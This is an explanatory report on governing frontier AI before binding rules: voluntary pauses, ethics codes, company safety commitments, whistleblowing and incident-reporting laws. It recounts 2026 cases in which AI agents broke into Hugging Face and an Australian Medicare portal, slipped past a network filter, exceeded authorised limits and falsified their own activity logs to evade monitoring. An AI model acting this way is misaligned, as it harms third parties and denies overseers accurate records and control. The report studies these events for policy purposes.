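The NIH, which funded most of the work, issued guidelines in July 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and showers on leaving, and three levels of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

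The guidelines bound laboratories that received NIH money, and companies complied voluntarily. Members of Congress proposed bills to regulate the research, but none passed. The NIH could amend its guidelines as researchers gained experience, and within a few years that experience suggested that the dangers were minimal.

### What made that pause easier

The NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored the guidelines, so a government sanction backed the scientists' self-restraint. The National Library of Medicine also credits their sense of professional duty and their familiarity with guidance from NIH committees. Frontier developers raise money from investors and customers instead. Their closest equivalent to a common funder is the companies that sell chips and cloud computing, which earn more when training continues.

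Academic biologists also gained little from secret experiments, because they needed to publish to get credit. But an AI developer can train a model in secret, use it internally for months and profit from it without telling anyone how it works.

The biologists' pause was also short and narrow. Seven months passed between the letter and the Asilomar meeting, and most other biological research continued. For an AI company, the dangerous step may be training its next product, on which it has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

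Commercial interests also existed in the 1970s. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the halt, and Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. But the industry was just beginning, whereas AI companies already have customers who could switch to a rival.

The biologists were also lucky that their fears were mostly wrong. They could loosen the rules as evidence came in, and nobody had to give up a profitable line of work for good. The case is strong evidence that a small scientific community can stop for a few months to think, but weaker evidence that it could hold back for years from something both dangerous and lucrative.

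### Do ethics codes change what developers do?

Software also has professional codes of ethics. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computing, adopted one in 1972 and updated it in 2018. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reading the code changed people's ethical decisions.

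Researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Each participant imagined being a lead developer at a fictional company and decided what to do in 11 difficult situations, such as whether to take a company's data home. The researchers told about half of them that the company valued strong ethical standards. The others saw a short version of the ACM code of ethics and a link to the full text. The two groups' answers did not differ by a statistically significant amount in any of the 11 situations.

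One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected a test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code of ethics said they would build such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not. AI developers face a similar temptation whenever a model's test scores affect whether they may sell it.

None of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to build the software, and the other students were significantly more likely to agree. Knowing a real case may influence people more than reading a principle does, although students who follow such news may differ in other ways.

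The experiment's choices were hypothetical, participants saw the code only briefly, and the sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Several studies in other fields found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, while others found no effect. Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), his university's news service, that he still thought the code worth maintaining, although he had found no effect on developers' decisions.

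Doctors also have a code of ethics, but they have much more besides. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt asked why the principles of medical ethics influence doctors and whether similar principles would influence AI developers. At least 84 groups had published principles for AI by then. He thought they would have less effect, because AI development lacks four things that medicine has:

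- A common aim and a legal duty to put someone else first. Doctors owe this duty to patients, whereas company staff mainly owe theirs to shareholders.
- A long professional history. Doctors revised their standards after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left men with syphilis untreated.
- Proven ways to turn principles into practice, such as ethics committees, licensing boards and detailed codes.
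- Strong legal and professional accountability.

Mittelstadt also warned that companies' declarations of principle give politicians a reason not to regulate.

His argument about vague principles is weaker for the most severe risks. People disagree about what makes an algorithm fair, but almost nobody thinks an AI system should help make a biological weapon. Frontier developers also work on a narrower set of problems than the AI industry he was describing. The lack of accountability is harder to answer. An AI researcher who ignores a safety rule can immediately take a job at a competitor, whereas a hospital can't employ a doctor who has lost her licence.

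### China's compulsory ethics reviews

A government can create some of the missing institutions by law. In April 2026 China's industry ministry and nine other departments published trial measures on ethics reviews for AI research and development. They apply to projects that may endanger human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Universities, companies and other organisations doing AI work must set up ethics committees, and those that can't may use an outside review centre.

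According to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a review works like this:

1. The project leader applies before the work starts, describing the algorithms, data, expected uses and plans for emergencies.
2. At least five committee members meet for a full review. The committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law.
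3. The committee approves the project, demands changes or rejects it, normally within 30 days. It looks at human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy.
4. If the project is on a government list of high-risk activities, experts convened by the authorities examine the committee's opinion within another 30 days.
5. The committee reviews the project again, usually at least once a year, or every six months if it is on the list. It can suspend or end the work.

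Zhu (2026), in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, reports that the measures single out, among others, systems that join people and machines and strongly affect behaviour or health. Geopolitechs adds systems that can mobilise public opinion and those that make highly autonomous decisions. These categories depend on what a system does rather than how much computing power went into it. A frontier model could fall into several of them, and its two reviews could then take 60 days, or longer in complex cases.

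This goes well beyond a voluntary code, because the committee can block a project before it starts. But the first committee usually belongs to the organisation it reviews, so its members may find it hard to reject an important project. The second review helps only with activities on the list.

State backing also means the state decides what counts as ethical. *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, the American research centre CSET's translation of the earlier draft, describes the committees' task as confirming that technology neither endangers lives nor undermines the social order led by the Communist Party. A committee with that task might block a harmless model that criticises the government. The system is also too new to have much of a record. The ministry launched a pilot programme only on 9 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*.

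### The White House and Seoul commitments

The US government instead asked companies for voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House on testing, security and openness. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The arrangement was designed to be interim, and the companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force.

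Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 76 per cent of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements.

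The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41. The frontier developers' higher scores are mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on their promises.

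Companies scored worst where a failure could be hardest to reverse. They averaged 17 per cent on protecting model parameters from theft, and 11 scored zero. The body of the paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but this is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none scored full marks. Some of the 11 hardly develop models, so the promise did not suit them well. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to let a federal institute test their models.

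These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Most of the commitments did not require publication, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security methods private. A published policy earned a point even if staff ignored it. The scores also don't show whether a company would have behaved differently without the commitments. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the government, which did not create any way to check compliance. They recommend more precise promises, tailored to each kind of company, with a public report on compliance.

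Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made a more demanding promise at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks setting the thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework, but can't easily tell whether it has broken its promise to stop.

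### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had made a similar promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model reached a certain capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the company would need stronger safeguards before going further. Under the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind.

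The policy seems to have changed what the company did. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing the company to develop better filters for dangerous biological content, as part of protections it activated in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. The voluntary practice also helped to shape binding rules, since some laws now require developers to publish such policies.

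On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections and added regular reports on risk. It promised to delay its most capable future models only if it has a significant lead, or if every competitor with a comparable model has shown strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. The promise therefore does not cover a close race in which one rival is careless, when a pause would hurt Anthropic most and might also be most needed.

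Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If careful companies stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company also found that test results were rarely clear. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, but a longer laboratory trial had ambiguous results, and developers had released more powerful models by the time such trials finished. Some of the strongest security measures were impossible for one company to implement alone.

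A weakness of the argument about careful companies is that any developer can make it. A company that sincerely believes it is the most responsible will always have a reason to continue, and its competitors may believe the same about themselves.

Williams and Freund, who wrote *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* for the Centre for the Governance of AI, were critical of the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They point out that the old policy already had an escape clause. Its first version allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but its second allowed them if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive duties or a pause. They think it is better to be honest about such limits than to retain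 a promise the company would not keep.

Williams and Freund still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A real pause would have been a credible sign that the danger was serious, because the company would have had to sacrifice something to pause. A report describing the danger will attract less attention. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

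Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered all such commitments worthless. ARI, which is campaigning for a binding federal law, claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over two years. Anthropic had published three further versions of its policy by the end of May 2026. A policy that a company can rewrite this easily suits a fast-moving technology, but competitors and the public can't rely on it for long.

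### Why it is hard to pause alone

A company that pauses loses time, customers and perhaps staff to those that continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose there are two companies, and the numbers below are one company's monthly gain, in invented units.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
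|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company continues | 4 | 1 |

The company gains 1 more by continuing than by pausing, whatever its rival does. If both therefore continue, each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

The companies face this choice again and again, which helps. If one of them breaks an agreement to pause, the other can resume as well. Suppose each values next month's gain at 90 per cent of this month's, and both continue forever once either discovers a breach. Keeping the agreement is worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30. Breaking it secretly for *k* months, then getting 1 a month after discovery, is worth:

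40 − 30 × 0.9ᵏ

This is more than 30 only if the company can hide the breach for at least 11 months. If continuing alone were worth 8 a month instead of 4, the value would be 80 − 70 × 0.9ᵏ, and four months of secrecy would be enough.

Quick detection makes an agreement more stable, while secrecy and large profits make it less so. An agreement is also less stable when it involves more companies. If each of six rivals independently had a 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all six would do so would be only 53 per cent.

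The example leaves out the danger. A company that thought its next model had a serious chance of causing a catastrophe would have a reason to stop regardless of what its rivals did. But developers are more likely to face an uncertain danger that falls mostly on other people. Restraint then depends on being able to check what rivals are doing, and voluntary promises usually provide no way to do that.

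### The calls and pauses of 2026

Later in 2026, employees and executives supported restraint more openly. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, staff of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its 1,134 first-day signatories all came from companies building frontier models and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The number of signatories soon passed 1,200. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

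The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that they wanted to be able to slow development if it ever became necessary. They did not promise to stop work, so signing required little of them. But each company could see from the letter that many people at its rivals would accept a slowdown, which makes it easier to propose one. That so many people at the frontier asked for government help also suggests that they did not expect their own restraint to be enough.

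In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress and for international cooperation. Anthropic also promised to admit independent evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei's call and promised to admit evaluators too.

A public promise by one company can prompt its main rival to make a similar one within days, at least when the measure is fairly cheap. Coordinating the pace of development is much harder, since each company has to give up revenue and trust the others to do the same. Competitors who agree to delay their products may also breach antitrust law, so even willing companies might need the government's permission.

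OpenAI's pauses are better evidence of restraint, because the company gave something up to make them. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its own training, and later said society might need time to adapt to new capabilities, Axios reported. OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and it restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. In late September it announced a broader pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got past a network filter, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

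No statute on frontier AI forced OpenAI to take any of these steps, and the company remained among the leaders. This counts against the strongest version of the race argument, in which even a brief pause is ruinous. A developer can apparently stop for a few weeks when it has a serious problem.

But OpenAI paused after its own systems misbehaved, and it had selfish reasons to do so. A model that breaks into other companies' computers exposes its maker to lawsuits, and customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. The harder case is a model that works well for paying customers but makes an attack on someone else more likely. None of these pauses tested whether a company would hold back such a model for months while a rival sold one.

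OpenAI also decided when it was safe to resume, and it did not need anyone else's approval. It released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the report that it had shelved GPT-6.1, and it may have fixed the problem in that time.

### Employees who warn outsiders

If a company breaks its promises in secret, its employees may be the only people who know. McNamara and colleagues recount that Volkswagen's engineers objected to their managers about the software that cheated emissions tests, but did not report it to the authorities. An engineer who does report her company may lose her job and find it hard to get another. Mittelstadt thought it unacceptable for the public to have to depend on individuals' willingness to take that risk.

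In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for whistleblower protections in an open letter. Broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity. If no law forbids a company to release a model with weak safeguards, an employee who reveals such a release may not have reported anything illegal. Employees who want to act on their professional ethics in such cases depend on law, which can make the dangerous conduct reportable and punish retaliation.

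Companies can offer some protection to staff who raise concerns. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously, promises not to retaliate, and says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns in public. This could reveal problems early, since staff may find it easier to speak to a colleague than to a government. But the company investigates complaints about itself and can change the policy.

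A small industry helps researchers agree to wait, but it also makes whistleblowing riskier. If only a dozen people have seen a test result, the company can probably guess who leaked it. An employee who angers one frontier developer has just a few others to apply to.

Bommasani and colleagues, in their advice to California, recommended clear whistleblower protections as a way to learn what developers do not disclose. SB 53 then prohibited frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger to public safety or a breach of the law, and required large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds the same danger may have to rely on general employment law.

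## Reporting to government as interim governance

A reporting law requires AI developers to tell the government things that officials might otherwise learn only from a whistleblower, who takes a personal risk by speaking. It demands less than a licence or a technical standard, because a developer can go on training and selling models as long as it keeps an agency informed. Many people who think detailed rules are premature therefore accept reporting as a first step. How much officials learn depends on what triggers a report, what it has to contain and how soon it arrives, and they may still be unable to act on it.

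### Four kinds of report

Governments can ask frontier developers for four kinds of information:

- Registration puts a developer or a model on an official list, with basic facts such as who owns the model and how much computing power went into it.
- Notice of a training run comes before or during training. The developer describes what it plans to train and how it will protect the result from theft.
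- Test results cover what a model can do, especially in areas such as hacking and biology, and how well its safeguards work.
- In an incident report, the developer tells an authority that a system has caused, or nearly caused, a defined kind of harm.

Suppose a company starts a large training run in March, releases the model in September and finds in December that the model has broken into someone's network. Officials would know about the model by March if companies had to report large training runs. If companies had to report only incidents, officials would first hear of it in December and would have to learn what it was during an emergency.

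The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield has argued for starting with registration. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), she, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that governments first find out which large models exist. A longer proposal that she co-wrote, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), would have developers record a model's architecture, its size, and the computing power and data used to train it. Governments would enforce this mainly by allowing other businesses to use only registered models, with fines as a secondary measure.

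That sanction would work well against a company that sells access to its models, since the company could lose its customers overnight, but it would do little about a model that a developer uses only internally.

Hadfield also co-wrote *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). Developers hold most of the safety-critical information about their own systems, and the paper proposes that they share it with government, other developers and civil society so that companies manage risks better and policymakers can write more precise rules. A rival developer needs to know about a flaw that its own model may share, while an official may also need to know which company has the flaw and what it is doing about it.

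Companies already share some information with each other. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement covers threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances that bear on national security or public safety.

### Why start with reporting

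Officials who don't know what developers are doing will write bad rules, and reports are a fairly cheap way to find out. Mistakes in a reporting law also do limited damage. If an agency asks for the wrong figures, companies waste some staff time, whereas a bad technical standard could hold back a useful model or allow a dangerous one.

One company's report can also help another find a problem it has missed. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, gave California legislators an example in August 2026, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 logs of its own tests and found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. OpenAI's disclosure was public, so Anthropic could act on it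 at once. If OpenAI had reported the same facts to an agency in confidence, the agency would have had to pass on a warning for Anthropic to benefit in the same way.

A government that starts with reports risks stopping there. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that more legislation might be needed later. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that when journalists asked the governor's office about the incidents of 2026, a spokesperson pointed to SB 53 and said it was designed to be updated.

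### The 2023 order and the 2024 proposed rule

The US government tried reporting first. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order set an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

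The reporting requirement's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president gather information about industries that supply the national defence. Commerce therefore had to explain why the military needed the information. It argued that weapons makers would depend on these models, so officials needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure, and that enemies might misuse them (Federal Register, 2024). BIS, the Commerce bureau in charge, also said in a statement that the reports were vital to checking that models could withstand cyberattacks.

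BIS sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024, three months after the order. In September it proposed a permanent system:

1. Each quarter, a company emails BIS if it plans to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations in the next six months, or to acquire a computing cluster above a certain size.
2. BIS sends questions about the training, the protection of the parameters, the results of safety tests and other risks.
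3. The company answers within 30 days. If BIS finds a response incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit it, and it has seven days to answer requests for clarification.
4. Once it has filed, the company reports every quarter until it has had nothing to declare for seven quarters in a row.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Spread across 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or a sixth of a full-time job. At $200 an hour, the whole industry would pay $1 million a year. The estimate leaves out the cost of the tests that the reports describe, but it is good evidence that reporting is cheap when few firms report.

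The quarterly timetable was rather slow for such a fast-moving technology. A notice due on 15 April would list runs planned up to mid-October. If a company decided on 20 April to start a three-month run on 1 May, its next notice would not be due until 15 July. Even if BIS sent its questions that day, it might not get answers until 14 August, after the training had finished.

The threshold for clusters also left a smaller gap. It applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations a second, or more than 100,000 chips if each chip's maximum is 10¹⁵. The 30,000 chips in the earlier example could train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations in about three months, and their owner would not have had to report the cluster. The company would still have had to report the training run.

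BIS had to keep the answers confidential. The proposed rule did not let BIS stop a training run or require a particular safeguard, although the Defense Production Act gave the government broad powers to inspect records and take sworn testimony.

The proposal was still not final in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. Republicans had promised in that year's platform to repeal Biden's order, which they said hindered innovation, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Commerce never finalised the rule. An executive order let officials begin collecting information within three months without a vote in Congress, but the next president could end the system in a day. No federal statute had replaced it by late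 2026.

### The duties now in force

States and the EU have since adopted their own reporting duties. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU AI Act already has reporting duties for general-purpose models, and the safety chapter of its code of practice adds deadlines for signatories.

| Law or code | When an incident report is due | Who receives it | Other reports |
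|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months; a public report with each new model |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Registration |
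| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Notice within two weeks once a developer knows that a model meets, or will meet, the compute threshold |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A safety report before release |

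Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to a summary of an article by Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. None of the federal proposals he describes has become law. One bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act from the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. Commerce would report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

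The deadlines matter less than the definition of an incident. The text of California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's parameters, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
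- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", so a developer that discovers the theft of its newest model has no duty under this clause to tell the state until somebody is hurt. Officials could do far more in the first hours after a theft than after an attack with the stolen model.

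The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, including serious harm to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the code, the five-day deadline also covers cyberattacks and the theft of a model's parameters.

California's incident report form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The law does not require the form to ask for the cause or what the developer has done to prevent a repeat. Developers and members of the public submit reports through an online portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

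The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports. After considering trade secrets and security, it may forward them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The public cannot get the reports through records requests, and even legislators may receive redacted versions (CalMatters, 2025). This secrecy probably makes companies more willing to be frank, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the state did anything with a report.

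### No count yet, and little enforcement

Nobody outside the government knows how many reports California has received. The Office of Emergency Services is due to give the legislature its first annual summary on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

That summary must be anonymous and aggregated, which will be difficult with so few companies. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only large frontier developer publicly known to meet the law's tests, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). If only one or two companies file reports, readers may be able to guess which company an incident concerns, and officials may leave out useful details to prevent that.

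Enforcement so far amounts to an allegation and an investigation. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). After the Hugging Face breach, California's attorney general announced an investigation of OpenAI. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

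### Two incidents against the clocks

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

The Hugging Face breach followed in July. Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were the likely cause. It said so publicly the next day.

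The hypothetical deadlines below assume that each rule was in force and covered both incidents, and that the reporting period began when OpenAI learned what its agents had done. The deadlines for the Medicare incident are ranges because OpenAI could have learned of it at any point in August.

| Rule | Medicare deadline | Hugging Face deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 4 August to 3 September | 23 July |
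| EU code, 5 days | 6 August to 5 September | 25 July |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, 7 days | 8 August to 7 September | 27 July |
| California, 15 days | 16 August to 15 September | 4 August |

OpenAI's public statement about Hugging Face would have met every deadline. Its notice to Australia could have met only California's, and only if the company learned of the incident on or after 26 August.

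California's law probably did not require a report of the Medicare incident. Opening files injured nobody, and nothing known about the case suggests that it caused a billion dollars of damage or that an agent deceived OpenAI. Any report would have gone to officials in Sacramento, who have no duty to tell a foreign government.

The state reached the same conclusion about Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold", as Mission Local reported. This is clearly right for the categories that require death, injury or catastrophic damage, but more doubtful for the deception category. About two weeks after the hearing, METR reported that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to get around monitoring.

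The statute excludes only tests designed to bring out deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes it as excluding the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so a court could find that the exclusion did not apply. The court would still have to decide whether the falsified logs showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is hard because the law provides no way to measure that risk.

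The EU code's five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches fits the Hugging Face attack better, but it is unclear how far the code applies to a test in the United States that partly involved an unreleased model. It is similarly unclear how far it applies to the Medicare case, because the harm was in Australia.

When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, but an analysis for the California Assembly describes the 15 days as running from the incident itself. On that reading, a report on the Medicare incident would have been due on 3 July, at least four weeks before OpenAI knew about the incident. A law can't sensibly punish a company for failing to report something it hasn't noticed, but a company has little reason to look hard for incidents if the deadline starts only when it discovers one.

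In May, OpenAI saw irregular activity by the agents but did not yet understand it. If that activity had counted as an incident, a 15-day reporting deadline would have expired by mid-June, almost four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Where information gets lost

An incident reaches the government only if the developer notices it, the legal definition covers it and the company reports it. Suppose developers notice 60 per cent of serious incidents, the law covers 30 per cent of those, and companies report 90 per cent of the ones it covers. The government would hear about 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.9, or roughly 16 per cent, of serious incidents. Perfect compliance would raise the figure only to 18 per cent, while doubling the share that the law covers would raise it to 32 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the incidents of 2026 suggest that detection and definitions are weaker than compliance.

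Undisclosed incidents also make the public record misleading. When KQED wrote about the breach in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a failure to contain a model. Meta disclosed incidents later, and in September Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May involving a German website. The companies that had disclosed nothing may have had safer systems, looked less carefully, or chosen to stay quiet.

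Officials can still learn more from voluntary disclosure than from the legal minimum. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that OpenAI's planned account of the breach would probably be more useful than anything the state would receive under SB 53. But OpenAI set the limits of that account. METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. They agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

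The government also needs staff who can understand the reports. Seven developers filing quarterly would send 28 summaries a year, which two or three specialists could read closely. Finding those specialists is harder, and California assigned the reports to an agency that also handles earthquakes and wildfires. At the August hearing, Snow described efforts by the agency's cybersecurity staff to help the state's more than 1,300 water districts. OpenAI's representative told legislators that outside firms were helping the company review billions of agent actions. An official with a short statement from the company and no comparable help could do little to check it.

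A report does not stop an incident by itself. According to KQED, the Hugging Face attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, so it would have been over before a 72-hour deadline expired. Reports are more useful for preventing the next incident, if somebody can act on them. California's emergency office can review a report and send it to others, but SB 53 does not let it order a developer to stop a test. By contrast, the European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw it from the EU market.

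### Proposed repairs

The most direct fix would be to widen the definition of a reportable incident. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed. These included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local he believed it would have covered the Hugging Face breach. The Office of Emergency Services says SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. An agency with few specialists could also miss an important case among hundreds of minor ones.

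Aviation collects reports of near misses without treating each one as an offence. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details and looks for patterns, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an accidental violation. A similar system for AI would be less able to keep companies anonymous because there are so few of them, but it could still let a developer warn its rivals about a weakness before that weakness causes harm.

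The law could also cover more models. Guru told the hearing that one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model, and she suggested revisiting the compute threshold. SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about such models.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to tighten security throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. A monitoring duty would address the problem that companies can't report what they haven't noticed, but it would take more work than reporting alone. OpenAI said its own new safeguards needed substantial engineering work and meaningful computing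 power.

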